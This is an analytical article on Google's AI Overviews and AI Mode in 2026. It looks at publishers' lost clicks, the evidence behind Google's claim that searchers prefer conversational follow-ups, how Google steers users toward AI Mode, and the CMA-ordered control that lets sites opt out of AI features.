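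Shepard also reports a "halo effect", in which the site's organic results got about 2.3% more clicks when an AI Overview also cited the site. He includes this in his total of 23%. On the same assumptions, the effect amounts to about 15 clicks in a month, too few to distinguish from chance by comparing totals. He found it was strongest on the pages that appeared most in AI answers, which makes it more believable, but it needs testing on a much bigger site.

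Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026) appeared four days after Shepard's article and almost certainly describes the same test, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. Both give the 21% figure and a possible lift for organic results, and Liu wrote that month that Zyppy was the only site whose owner had publicly reported using the setting.

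The 21% measures what a site loses when it alone gives up its citations, because Google kept showing AI Overviews with links to other sites while Zyppy was out. The test didn't measure how many clicks the site would get if nobody saw an AI Overview, so it doesn't show that AI Overviews benefit sites overall. A site could lose a fifth of its clicks by leaving and still have had more visitors before the summaries existed.

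Zyppy isn't a typical site either. Shepard says he had done "a fair bit" of work to win citations, and his article links to his own checklist for winning them. The closest match in the December figures is Schwartz's Search Engine Roundtable, which had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall. Both sites publish articles for people who work in search, and those readers may be unusually curious about which pages an AI answer cites.

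## Do searchers prefer conversational follow-ups, as Google says?

Some searchers probably prefer conversational follow-ups, at least for some kinds of question. But Google has published no evidence that most people prefer the overlay to the old "Show more" button, and nearly all the outside research is about something else.

### What Google said in January and August

Stein justified the new design in one sentence of his launch post. Google had found in testing that "people prefer an experience that flows naturally into a conversation", and that follow-up questions were more helpful when they kept the context of the AI Overview. He left out most of what a reader would need to judge this:

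- who took part, in which countries and on what kinds of search
- what Google compared the new design with
- what counted as preferring it, such as survey answers, taps or return visits
- how large the difference was

The most important omission is what Google compared conversational follow-ups with. The old button is the obvious candidate, but Google may instead have compared follow-ups that keep the context with ones that lose it. Almost anyone would rather type "Is it safe for dogs?" than explain the weedy lawn again, but that wouldn't mean they wanted a screen over their search results.

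Google made a similar claim in August, when it began expanding some AI Overviews automatically. A spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that in Google's research "users find Search more helpful and engage deeper in follow-up exploration." This is slightly more informative because it mentions two outcomes, the first of which sounds like a survey answer and the second like a count of follow-up questions or time spent. But the spokesperson gave no figures. Google also expands the summary only on topics where its systems expect this to be most useful, so a good result there may not carry over to the overlay, which opens for anyone who taps the button.

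As of early December 2026, Google doesn't seem to have published the missing details for either claim.

### Liking a feature, choosing it and using it

Google could find out what people prefer by asking them, letting them choose, or watching how much they use a feature, and these methods can produce different results.

If Google asks the owner of the weedy lawn whether follow-up questions are helpful, and the owner says yes, that is a stated preference. Saying yes doesn't commit the owner to anything, and they may never type a follow-up again. Google would get much better evidence by letting the owner try both buttons for a fortnight and keep one, because the owner would have used both and would have to keep using the one they chose.

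If Google replaces the old button and counts taps, it learns only how often people use the default. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 people searching about lawns tap "Show more" to finish reading, both before and after the change. Use of the overlay would rise from zero to 40,000, even if all of them would rather have kept the old button.

Typed questions are better evidence of what people want than taps, because typing takes more effort. But a rise in questions can also mean that the results have got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Two of the company's main measures rose anyway, searches per person by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better beside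 bad results.

The researchers explain the problem by splitting up the number of searches:

*searches per person = visits per person × searches per visit*

A visit here starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Bing's team wanted visits per person to rise, because satisfied people come back. More searches per visit could mean people were struggling, and fewer could mean they had given up. Someone who visits 10 times a month and searches twice each time makes 20 searches. If the results get worse, the same person might visit only 9 times but need an average of 2.5 searches per visit, which raises the total to 22.5 even though the person is less happy and has started going elsewhere.

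"Engage deeper" describes what people do within a visit, which is the ambiguous part of the formula. Google may well use better measures internally.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in clicks after an AI summary. Search engineers usually treat more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the person found it useful. After a summary, though, a long stay on a website could mean that the summary failed or that it made the person curious about something new. A follow-up question about dogs is just as ambiguous, because the lawn summary may have needed to mention pets, or a good answer may have got the owner thinking.

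The researchers, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, therefore also used direct ratings. About 5,400 people used a card under the AI summaries on a commercial search engine to score the summaries from 1 to 5, producing ratings for 6,589 searches. Google could put the same card in the overlay and under the old design, then publish the average score for each.

### Carl Hendy's objection

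In late May 2026 Carl Hendy, an SEO consultant who founded Audits.com, tried to trace the public claims that searchers prefer conversational follow-ups back to their sources. He wrote on LinkedIn that every one of them led to Google, according to PPC Land (2026).

Hendy described an event in Sydney where Google said that AI was making Search grow, that people were searching more, and that they were happier. He complained that the evidence mixed different data sources, some of them years old. The claim about happiness seemed to rest on an update Google had written for its shareholders.

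He mainly argued that use rises automatically when a company builds AI into the default product, so growing use showed that the rollout was succeeding but didn't measure what people prefer.

This argument holds for AI Overviews, which Google shows without asking users. It is less convincing for AI Mode, which people have to select, as BGR's *Why Are People Ditching Google Search?* (2026) points out. The overlay falls in between, because it opens by default but users have to type a question to enter AI Mode from it.

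Hendy also can't show that Google is wrong. A company's claim can be true even when the company is its only source, especially when no one else has the data.

### What the Google/Ipsos survey asked

The only outside research Hendy found behind the claims was a survey Google had commissioned. The polling company Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. It asked, among other things, what they used AI for, how much they trusted it and how they thought it would affect jobs.

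Hendy is correct that Ipsos never asked people whether they would rather have an AI answer or web results. Ipsos also couldn't have told Google much about the overlay, because the first recordings of that design appeared only days before the interviews ended.

He called the survey general AI research, which is mostly fair, but one question did deal with search. Ipsos asked half the sample how excited they were about AI in web search:

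| | All 21 countries | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very excited | 46% | 28% | 34% | 87% |
| Somewhat excited | 29% | 32% | 29% | 9% |
| Not that excited or not at all | 19% | 30% | 32% | 3% |
| Don't know | 6% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Across all the countries, web search ranked first among the 12 listed uses of AI, one point ahead of discovering medicines. That is better for Google than Hendy's account suggests. But people can be excited about AI in search and still want to see the ordinary results, and about as many Americans were unexcited as excited.

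The international average gives each country roughly the same weight, so Singapore counts for about as much as India. Outside the United States, Ipsos drew its sample from online panels and from people it recruited as they browsed the web. These respondents may be keener on technology than other people in their countries.

Hendy emphasized trust. Only 3% of Americans in the survey trusted AI "a great deal" to give accurate information, against 49% of Nigerians. That figure makes Americans seem much more hostile to AI than they were, because it leaves out the 38% who trusted it "a fair amount". The other 58% trusted it only a little or not at all. On a separate question, 55% of Americans thought AI was having a positive effect on how people access information, and 22% thought the effect was negative.

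Google focused mainly on usage when it presented the results. *From experimental to essential* (2026) featured a chart showing that the share of people in the United States who had used a chatbot at least once in the year doubled from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Those people didn't necessarily want a chatbot in their search results.

### Why Google might still be right

Google can run A/B tests on its search engine that outsiders can't, randomly splitting users between an old and a new version and comparing what they do. These tests can include huge numbers of people doing searches that matter to them, and they don't rely on people's memory of a button they barely noticed.

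Google also rejects most of what it tests, or at least did in 2009. Kohavi and colleagues cite about 12,000 randomised experiments at Google that year, of which only about 10% led to business changes. If Google is still that selective, the overlay passed a test that most ideas fail. But Google chose the measures of success and hasn't said whether they included advertising revenue.

The growth of AI Mode is better evidence. In May 2026 its usage was more than doubling every quarter, according to Google figures reported in Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026). People don't usually keep typing questions into a tool they find useless. Some of the growth must have come from Google adding more ways to reach AI Mode, including the overlay, but users still had to choose to type a question.

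The same article cites the research firm SparkToro, which found that only 0.34% of searches between January and April moved into AI Mode, while more than 20% showed an AI Overview. Even if all those moves started from an AI Overview, fewer than 2% of searches with an Overview led to AI Mode. Similarweb's much higher figure for October suggests that the share has risen, though the two firms measured different things.

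People may like follow-ups even if they rarely ask them. Most searches don't need one, and someone who asks one a week may be very glad of it. But the overlay also changes the page for everybody who only wanted to finish reading. A feature can be popular with the people who use it and a slight nuisance to a larger number who don't, and the phrase "people prefer" describes only the first group.

Independent evidence on satisfaction provides little support for Google's claim that searchers prefer conversational follow-ups. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews barely changed searchers' satisfaction, and many of the people sent to AI Mode dropped out.

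### Does it depend on the question?

Greg Sterling, a longtime local search analyst, replied to Hendy that preference "very much depends on the category". His survey data suggested that people may like talking to an AI without trusting its answers or preferring them to ordinary results, PPC Land reported.

A survey from March 2026 supports him on the category. For Orbit Media's *The AI-Search Adoption Survey* (2026), the web design agency and the survey company QuestionPro asked 1,110 Americans whether they preferred an AI chatbot or a search engine for particular tasks:

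| Task | Prefer AI chat |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 40% |
| Medical information | 36% |
| Planning a vacation | 35% |
| Recommendations | 32% |
| Quick facts | 29% |
| Local businesses | 24% |

AI Mode is a fairly good fit for a lawn owner who wants to kill weeds without harming the dog, because that problem is solved step by step, but not for someone looking for a garden centre. Quick facts had the biggest increase, up from 23% a year earlier.

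This is the closest thing to Hendy's missing question, but Orbit Media compared chatbots such as ChatGPT with search engines, while AI Mode is a chat inside a search engine. People's answers about their own habits also aren't entirely reliable. In the same survey, 7% said they had turned off AI summaries in search, which Google doesn't allow. Some of them probably meant the "Web" filter.

Other surveys measure use or trust. In February 2026, 60% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they read AI summaries at the top of search results. The figure was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over. Many people may read the summaries because they come first on the page.

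PPC Land cites a poll of 2,202 Americans in which 15% trusted AI search platforms "a lot" and 63% double-checked the answers. Morning Consult conducted the poll for Yelp, which competes with Google for local searches, though PPC Land calls it independent research.

### DuckDuckGo's voters and new users

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, asked the public about AI in search in January 2026. Its founder, Gabriel Weinberg, invited people to join a live public vote in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*. TweakTown's *AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand* reported that 90% of about 175,000 votes were for "no AI".

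We can infer very little about searchers in general from the result, because the voters selected themselves. Cyber Daily's *DuckDuckGo asks, and the people answer* (2026) reported that DuckDuckGo announced the poll on Reddit. People who object to something are more likely to vote. Suppose 1,000 people see the invitation and 300 of them dislike AI in search. If 90 of those 300 vote, but only 10 of the other 700 do, 90% of the votes will be against AI even though only 30% of the people invited dislike it. TweakTown also points out that DuckDuckGo's users care unusually strongly about privacy. The poll had no option for people who want AI in only some searches.

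The company's installs are more interesting, because installing an app takes some effort. After Google announced a large expansion of AI in Search in May, DuckDuckGo's US installs rose by an average of 18.1% over six days, compared with the week before. The increase peaked at 30.5% on 25 May, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs after Google put more AI into Search* (2026). Visits to the AI-free version of its site rose by 22.7% on average. PPC Land reported that the analytics firm Apptopia separately estimated a 29% rise in daily US downloads, so the increase was probably real.

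But DuckDuckGo started from a small base, with about 0.9% of the world's search market at the end of 2024. If its app normally got 10,000 installs a day in the United States, an 18.1% rise would add about 11,000 people over the six days. Some would have gone back to Google within a week, and others may have installed the app because they read about it in the news. The episode is good evidence that some people dislike Google's direction enough to try something else, but it doesn't show how many. They were also reacting to the announcements in May, four months after the overlay launched.

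### A test that would settle it

Hendy wanted someone to show comparable people the same search with and without an AI answer, and ask which they preferred. The test would cover different countries and tasks, and the people running it would have no commercial stake in the result. He noted that Google had discontinued a survey tool suited to this.

His test would show whether people want AI answers at all. The claim about follow-ups needs a different comparison, between three designs on a phone:

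- the old button
- a summary that lengthens in place and has a box for follow-up questions, with the organic results still below it
- the overlay

Without the middle design, searchers who prefer conversation would appear to prefer the overlay. Google has already tested something like the middle design on computers.

Each person would use all three designs in random order, for two weeks at a time. After a random sample of searches, participants would report on their phones whether they had found what they needed. The sample has to include people who never typed a follow-up, since the overlay affects them too. The researchers would also track how often people came back to search, the measure that Bing's team favoured. At the end, everyone would choose a design to keep, with none preselected, and could change their mind a month later.

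A study of about 800 people choosing between two designs is usually enough to tell a 55–45 split from an even one. Testing three designs, with separate results for topics such as health, shopping and travel, would take several thousand people. Google could find that many in minutes, but outside researchers would find it much harder because they would need a way to change Google's results page on thousands of phones.

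### Why publishers would still object

Even if the test came out 70–30 in favour of the overlay, websites could still be losing visits for the same reason people liked it. A searcher who gets the whole answer in a chat doesn't have to open three websites, close their cookie notices and look for the relevant paragraph.

The searcher gets that benefit at the publisher's expense. In the invented example of the gardening site, a thousand visits bring in $15 from advertising, so each lost visit costs the site a cent and a half. Searchers wouldn't notice that loss and have no reason to consider it, but it adds up for the site when it happens thousands of times a month.

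People also can't express a preference about pages that don't exist yet. If the gardening site stops testing weedkillers because the work no longer pays, next year's AI answers will have less to draw on. A six-week test wouldn't detect this, and one searcher clicking on the site out of loyalty couldn't prevent it.

A real preference for conversational follow-ups would still affect the right response to the lost clicks. If people greatly value the conversation, taking it away would hurt them, and some would probably move to ChatGPT, which might not help websites. If they are just as happy with a follow-up box that leaves the results on the page, Google could stop covering the results without making search worse for anyone.

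## Is AI Mode becoming the default way to search?

AI Mode isn't the default way to search Google. As of early December 2026, typing a question and pressing Enter still brings up a results page. But Google has kept adding ways into AI Mode since January, and for some searches on computers, an AI answer now fills the window before the user clicks anything.

People use "default" in two senses. AI Mode would be the formal default if pressing Enter opened it, and Google's denials cover only this sense. It could also become the default in practice if Google designed the results page so that most people ended up in AI Mode, without changing what Enter does.

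### From the April test to the May launch

Brodie Clark found the new design on a computer in early April, about ten weeks after the phone launch. When he clicked "Show more", Google took him to a screen much like AI Mode instead of offering the usual "Dive deeper" button. Search Engine Roundtable reported that he called it the closest Google had come to "AI Mode as the default". He could still scroll down to the organic results.

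On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google launched the route from AI Overviews to AI Mode "across desktop and mobile, worldwide", according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. Phone users had been able to ask follow-up questions this way since January, so the change mainly affected computer users. Someone searching on a laptop would now see a shortened summary and could click "Show more" to see the rest and an "Ask anything" box. Typing a question in the box would open AI Mode. Google didn't say in the announcement where the organic results would appear after the user clicked "Show more".

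Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one, seamless AI Search experience". In that description, people still go through a results page between their first question and the follow-up.

Google also rebuilt the search box that day. It grows to fit long questions, accepts images and files, and suggests ways to complete a question. Google told TechRadar that the suggestions help people write long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful" (*This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI*, 2026). Robby Stein told The Verge that people who ask questions in natural language will "reliably" see an AI Overview, according to Techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026).

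The new box could therefore increase the number of AI answers without any change to the default. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 64.7% of question searches and 9.5% of other searches. At those rates, if 20 of every 100 searches are questions, about 21 of the 100 will get an AI Overview. If the suggestions turn another 20 searches into questions, the total rises to about 32. This assumes that a reworded search is as likely to get an AI Overview as one that was a question from the start.

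### What Google denied

Liz Reid said at the conference that "Google search is AI search through and through", and TechCrunch wrote that Google Search as people knew it was over. Over the next few days, Google denied TechCrunch's claim to reporters.

Google gave its fullest statement to Press Gazette, the trade publication for British journalism. "AI Mode is not the default experience in Search," a spokesperson said, adding that people would continue to see blue web links as well as AI responses. Brooker reported that a standard text search, or a visual search with Google Lens, still leads to the results page. People can choose to continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode, or go there directly with the AI Mode button or the "plus" icon in the search box.

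Google told a HuffPost editor, "It doesn't happen automatically—people have to choose to navigate to AI Mode." Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026) presented this as a relief and reassured readers that they could scroll past the AI answer or disable it, although they can't disable it.

TechRadar asked Google whether people who wanted to avoid AI could opt out of the new box. Google replied that these users would "continue to get a range of results". TechRadar concluded that they could not opt out, and that the classic results would probably appear below the AI Overview.

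These statements seem accurate, but Google promised less than a worried publisher might think. It said the links would stay on the page but didn't say how far down. It also described how Search worked in May without ruling out a different default later.

SEO consultant Marie Haynes accepted that AI Mode had not become the default, "but boy are we getting close to that" (PPC Land, 2026). She pointed out that ordinary searches already produced AI Overviews and that follow-up questions led straight into AI Mode, where she hadn't needed to click on any websites.

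### Three views of the damage

The experts Brooker quoted in Press Gazette disagreed about how much the May changes would hurt publishers.

Lily Ray, who by then had founded the consultancy Algorythmic, called it "a big deal" that AI Mode hadn't become the default and said many businesses could "breathe a small sigh of relief". She still expected the new features to reduce organic traffic "across the board", because Google was offering more tools and answers on its own pages. But she thought shops and local businesses might sell to a larger share of their remaining visitors, because Google would have tailored those visitors' results to what they wanted.

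Ray also predicted that Google would make AI Mode the default "once they figure out how to drive as much ad revenue" from it as from ordinary search. Readers can check this prediction against Google's financial results, unlike her guess in December about the company's motives.

Steven Wilson-Beales was gloomier. He thought AI answers had already taken the broad, early-stage searches that many publishers depended on, so he called the announcement "one more nail in the coffin" for anyone still pursuing those readers. He expected few people at first to use Google's new search agents, which watch the web for a user and send updates. He was more worried about the direction Google was taking, and thought publishers that relied too heavily on any one platform would suffer most.

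Barry Adams, who advises news publishers on SEO, expected little extra damage. People were already moving from AI Overviews into AI Mode "to a certain extent", he said, so publishers might lose only "a little bit more traffic" if the move became easier. He also doubted that many people would use the advanced features, because they search on impulse.

Adams thought breaking news was "relatively safe" because somebody has to report an event before an AI can summarise it, and because he expected Google to keep showing Top Stories boxes for news searches. He advised publishers who want traffic to stop producing articles that AI Overviews already replace.

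Wilson-Beales and Adams disagree less than they seem to. Both think AI answers had already taken much of the traffic for general information, and Adams is comparing May with a situation that was already bad. His estimate of a small extra loss is plausible because the new route to AI Mode affects only people who expand a summary or ask another question, but it hasn't been tested.

His argument about breaking news is stronger, because Google tends not to show AI Overviews for it. This protects the first report of a fire or an election result more than a newspaper's explainer a week later.

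Another consultant, Jibon Kumar Jith, thought follow-up questions were the "real trap". He argued that people would start on the ordinary results page, but Google would lock them into a "zero-click loop" as soon as they asked for clarification. "Lock" is too strong, because people can leave AI Mode and some click links inside it. But he is right that the results page can remain the default for first searches even if people continue those searches in AI Mode.

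### The summaries that expand by themselves

On 27 August, Chris Long, co-founder of the SEO agency Nectiv, searched for "algorithmic" on a computer. The AI Overview opened in full, with the "Ask anything" box already showing. "Holy moly SEOs," he wrote on X, adding that this was how Google "continues to push AI Mode as the default search experience".

Barry Schwartz reproduced it the next day. In *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (2026), he said he thought everyone had expected the change, but called it "not good for publishers, not good at all" because the longer answer pushed the organic results far down the page. In *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (2026), on Search Engine Land, he described it as an "AI Mode type of experience" inside the main search page.

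Google confirmed the change, which it limits to certain topics. Stein told Schwartz that the expansion stops if someone has already started scrolling, so that they don't lose their place. People who scroll straight to the links therefore avoid the longer summary, but anyone who pauses to read the first lines gets it.

Android Authority's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) tested how widely the change applied. On a computer, every request to define a term produced an expanded summary, and many of these summaries filled the whole browser window. The same searches on a phone still produced shortened summaries. Schoon's *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (2026), published by 9to5Google the same day, called the change "widely applied".

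| Stage | Device | What the user sees | Where the organic results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| January launch | Phone | A tap on "Show more" opens an overlay with the full summary and a question box | Underneath the overlay |
| April test | Computer | A click on "Show more" opens a screen like AI Mode | Further down, by scrolling |
| May launch | Both | People can expand the summary and type a question to enter AI Mode | Under the overlay on phones; not specified for computers after the click |
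| August expansion | Computer | For some searches, the full summary and question box appear without a click | On the same page, far below the summary |

The August design is milder than the overlay because it covers nothing, but it is also harsher because it reaches people who would never have clicked "Show more". A dictionary site could lose readers who used to glance at two lines of summary and then scroll down the page.

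Long's description is more precise than Schwartz's headline that Google was pushing searchers into AI Mode. The question box now appears by default for these searches, but people enter AI Mode only if they use the box.

### More ways in, and a few missing buttons

Google added or tested several more routes into AI Mode in the autumn:

- In September it tested an AI Mode button in the search bar on the results page, as Schwartz's *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page* (2026) showed.
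- In October it tried putting AI Mode's sidebar, with the user's chat history, beside the ordinary results, according to Schwartz's *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page* (2026).
- Later that month it tested bubbles at the top of AI Overviews. They looked like ways to narrow a search, but clicking one opened AI Mode, as described in Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (2026).

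Some people then noticed that AI Mode was missing. Len Raleigh, who runs a marketing firm, opened Google in a private browsing window and found no AI Mode button on the homepage, though he still had it on other machines. On 13 November, Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of a results page with no AI Mode tab and an AI Overview with no "Ask anything" box. Schwartz's *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (2026) quotes his post: "Are they really testing removing AI Mode."

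The timing made this look like a retreat. At the end of October, Google said lower earnings from AI Mode were one reason that growth in search revenue had slowed (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026). Its parent company, Alphabet, then lost $482 billion in market value, and Raleigh's screenshot appeared two days after the earnings remarks (Rijo, *Is AI Mode doomed?*, 2026). Steele wondered whether Google had decided that AI Mode wasn't worth offering to people it couldn't track for advertising (*Google spent months pushing AI mode*, 2026).

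Schwartz had a more ordinary explanation, which is probably right. He wrote in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar* (2026) that Google often hides a feature from a tiny group of users to compare them with everyone else. He couldn't reproduce either sighting. A company worried about its earnings would have good reason to run such a comparison, but running one doesn't mean it has decided to remove the button.

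On 11 November, however, Schwartz reported that Google was expanding AI Overviews by default for all definition searches, and that in his own example the overview filled the visible page (*Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, 2026). Android Authority had seen a similar design in August, but Gabe's saved copies from shortly before November showed shortened summaries or none at all. Google may have withdrawn the design and brought it back, or shown it to only some people in between.

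On 19 November Stein announced a new sidebar on the desktop homepage that lets people return to recent AI searches. The redesign also added buttons for creating images, uploading files and brainstorming, and began phasing out the "Google Search" button, according to Mehta in *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (2026). Schwartz reported in *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page* (2026) that Google had called the three buttons a limited test in August. Within about three months they were rolling out worldwide.

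The loss of the "Google Search" button is less dramatic than it looks. Mehta notes that pressing Enter or choosing a suggested search still brings up regular results. Schwartz's *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (2026) shows that about a week later, Google turned the homepage's AI Mode button into a switch between AI Mode and regular search. People who open AI Mode by mistake can now use the same button to return to regular search.

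### Formal default or steering?

Google has not made AI Mode the formal default for ordinary typed searches, but it has repeatedly changed the search page in ways that lead people towards it. Searches with attachments come closest to an exception, because adding a file or browser tab to the search box and asking a question takes people straight to AI Mode.

Google is fairly open about steering users toward AI Mode. Reid said in May that Google wanted to remove the "friction" between the two products so that most users "don't have to think about where to go", Techyes reported. In November she described follow-up questions as a strong way to show people they can go further, according to Gabe's summary of a podcast interview.

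She also said in that interview that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web", as quoted in Schwartz's *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (2026). She gave a page with the time zone in Japan as an example of one nobody needs, but she thought people who love fashion would still want to read fashion blogs. This is close to Adams's advice, though Reid has an interest in telling publishers that the pages they are losing weren't worth much.

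Most searches still don't use AI Mode, despite Google's steering. It had a 6.8% share in Similarweb's October data. If that share doubled every quarter, roughly the pace Google reported in May for AI Mode queries, it would pass half in July 2027. Growth rarely continues at that rate for long, so this is closer to the fastest plausible case than to a forecast.

Ray's condition for a formal default had not been met by the autumn either, because AI Mode was still earning less than ordinary search. Steele reported that Google is trying to increase that revenue by placing sponsored results in follow-up answers.

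Google is also working on the more basic problem that a chat is an awkward way to reach a website you already know. In early December, AI Mode began showing a card for such searches that looks like the first organic result, sometimes with no AI answer, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (2026). That would make AI Mode easier to use as a default, and it would give a site that people search for by name a link at the top of the page.

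## Can publishers keep their content out?

On 28 January 2026, the day after Google launched the overlay, the CMA proposed letting publishers stop Google from using their pages in its AI answers. Google said the same day that it was exploring ways to do this. Since 31 August any website has been able to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search, but hardly any seem to have left.

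### The first reactions

The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, since regulatory proposals take time to prepare. In October 2025 the CMA had given Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google treats people and businesses in the UK. The CMA now proposed rules to give publishers more choice over AI uses of their work, more information about those uses and clearer credit.

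Ron Eden, who works on product management at Google, responded that he was optimistic about offering more choice but warned against controls that made search "fragmented or confusing", according to SiliconANGLE's *UK government to allow publishers to opt out of Google data scraping* (2026).

The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American news publishers, said it was "cautiously optimistic". Its president, Danielle Coffey, said Google was finally starting to listen, "although only in response to sustained regulatory pressure". She wanted the same right in the United States, with no penalty in ordinary search.

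Barry Schwartz asked his followers on X whether they would block Google from using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Of just over 350 people who answered, 33.2% said yes, 41.9% said no and 24.9% weren't sure, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2026).

Schwartz's longer article, *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features*, called the respondents publishers, but he had polled the SEO community about a control that didn't exist yet. He pointed out that how many would actually block the features would depend on how easy the control was to use.

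### What refusing used to cost

Website owners already had three ways to restrict what Google did with their pages:

| Control | Keeps the site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot, or adding a "noindex" tag | Yes | Pages disappear from the results or appear without a description |
| Removing snippets | Yes | Listings lose their text, and some of their clicks |
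| Blocking Google-Extended | No | None |

Site owners can block Googlebot, the crawler that collects pages for Google's index, using robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. But the organic results come from the same index, so the gardening site would have lost its ordinary listing as well as its place in the lawn summary. Liu notes that DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA that this was "not commercially viable".

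A snippet is the line or two of text under a search result. Removing it keeps the page in the results but gives people less reason to click. When Google tested a similar display in 2019, news publishers' traffic fell 45%, according to Liu. At that rate, the gardening site's 4,000 monthly visits would fall to 2,200, and the AI Overview would still appear, based on other sites' pages. Only 0.2% of the listings in Liu's data had no snippet.

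Blocking Google-Extended, which Google introduced in September 2023, keeps a site's content out of the training of Gemini models without hurting the site's search visibility. But AI Overviews also draw on pages that Google retrieves at the time of the search, and blocking Google-Extended doesn't prevent that. Before the new setting became available, sites that blocked Google-Extended were still cited in 40% of the AI Overviews on searches where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

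Some scholars call the old arrangement a tie, meaning that a company supplies something people can't do without only if they also accept a second deal. A site that wanted a normal listing in Google Search also had to let Google use its content in AI Overviews.

### What the new setting does

The CMA finalised its rules on 3 June. Google must give site owners effective controls over AI uses of their content, and it can't demote a site for using those controls. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gave Google six months for most of the work and nine months, until early March 2027, to let owners exclude individual pages.

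The order covers what Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google went further and promised the setting to sites everywhere. The first UK sites could use it from 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*, and all sites from 31 August.

Site owners can find the setting in Search Console, and sites are included by default. It can apply to a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory, so the gardening site could exclude a folder of weedkiller tests and leave its general advice in. Google's *Search generative AI control* says exclusion usually takes a day or two. After that, Google's AI features no longer link to the excluded pages or use them as input for answers. Google also says the setting doesn't affect ranking elsewhere in Search.

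Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive had called the option "nonsensical" in June. He told Digiday that publishers needed a way to stop Google's AI from pulling information from their sites, and that a "cosmetic" switch wouldn't do this. But according to Google's help page, the setting covers the information behind an answer as well as the links.

He was right that it doesn't cover training. Site owners still need Google-Extended to opt out of that, and the CMA's order doesn't require Google to remove what its models have already learned. Google may also use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages that a publisher has withdrawn. The Financial Times and the Guardian's owner were among those who objected, but the CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone.

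Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI, so that they could block the AI one themselves. The CMA decided this would work about as well as the new controls but would be less proportionate. It also argued that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally.

No control can keep facts out. If another site repeats the weedkiller test results in its own words, Google can cite that site.

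### Refusing only the follow-up

A single setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, so publishers can't use it to refuse AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. A publisher might reasonably want to do that because AI Overviews, at least at first, appear on the same page as the organic results.

Several publishers and trade bodies asked the CMA for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that people use the two products differently, and that publishers might feel they had to be in AI Overviews because these are so prominent. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work, but rejected them because they would add complexity and it hadn't seen evidence that they were necessary.

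Google told the regulator that AI Overviews and AI Mode were "increasingly functioning as a unified experience". It was arguing mainly against publishing separate figures for each product, but the same argument applies against separate controls. Linking the products in January made Google's description more accurate and strengthened its case for treating them as one.

Opting out doesn't remove the overlay either. If the gardening site opts out, people who search for the lawn question still see an AI Overview, and tapping "Show more" still opens an overlay that covers the organic results, including the site's own link.

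### Why publishers hesitated

In June many publishers expected few of their peers to opt out. They mainly complained that, without click figures for the AI features, they couldn't tell how many visits they would lose. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, told Digiday that with enough data "we could make that decision very quickly". Without it, he expected a careful evaluation and "probably testing as well".

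Little had changed by October. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of Digiday's reporting, quotes Chris Dicker, who runs the company that owns Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off". He didn't want to switch off a large part of his business without knowing how much traffic it produced, especially around Black Friday.

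Search Engine Journal warned that a news site leaving the AI features might also lose its place in Top Stories boxes, because some AI Overviews contain these boxes.

Money may also have kept some publishers from opting out. Google has reportedly threatened to drop publishers from its trial AI deals if they do, according to Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*. The word "travesty" comes from Eugene Huang, who urged publishers at a London event to try the setting while they still had traffic to experiment with. Huang co-founded Prorata, which sponsored the discussion and promises publishers a share of revenue from AI answers, so he could gain if they relied less on Google.

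### How Liu looked for sites that left

Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the organic results but stopped appearing as sources in AI Overviews. The study covers 202,335 sites and archived American results pages for 129,057 search terms. For each term, Liu used two pages from before 31 August and one from after. The latest page in the study was captured on 19 November.

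About 22,000 of the sites already blocked at least one AI crawler. If any owners had stayed in AI Overviews only because of the old search penalty, the owners of these sites should have been among the first to leave.

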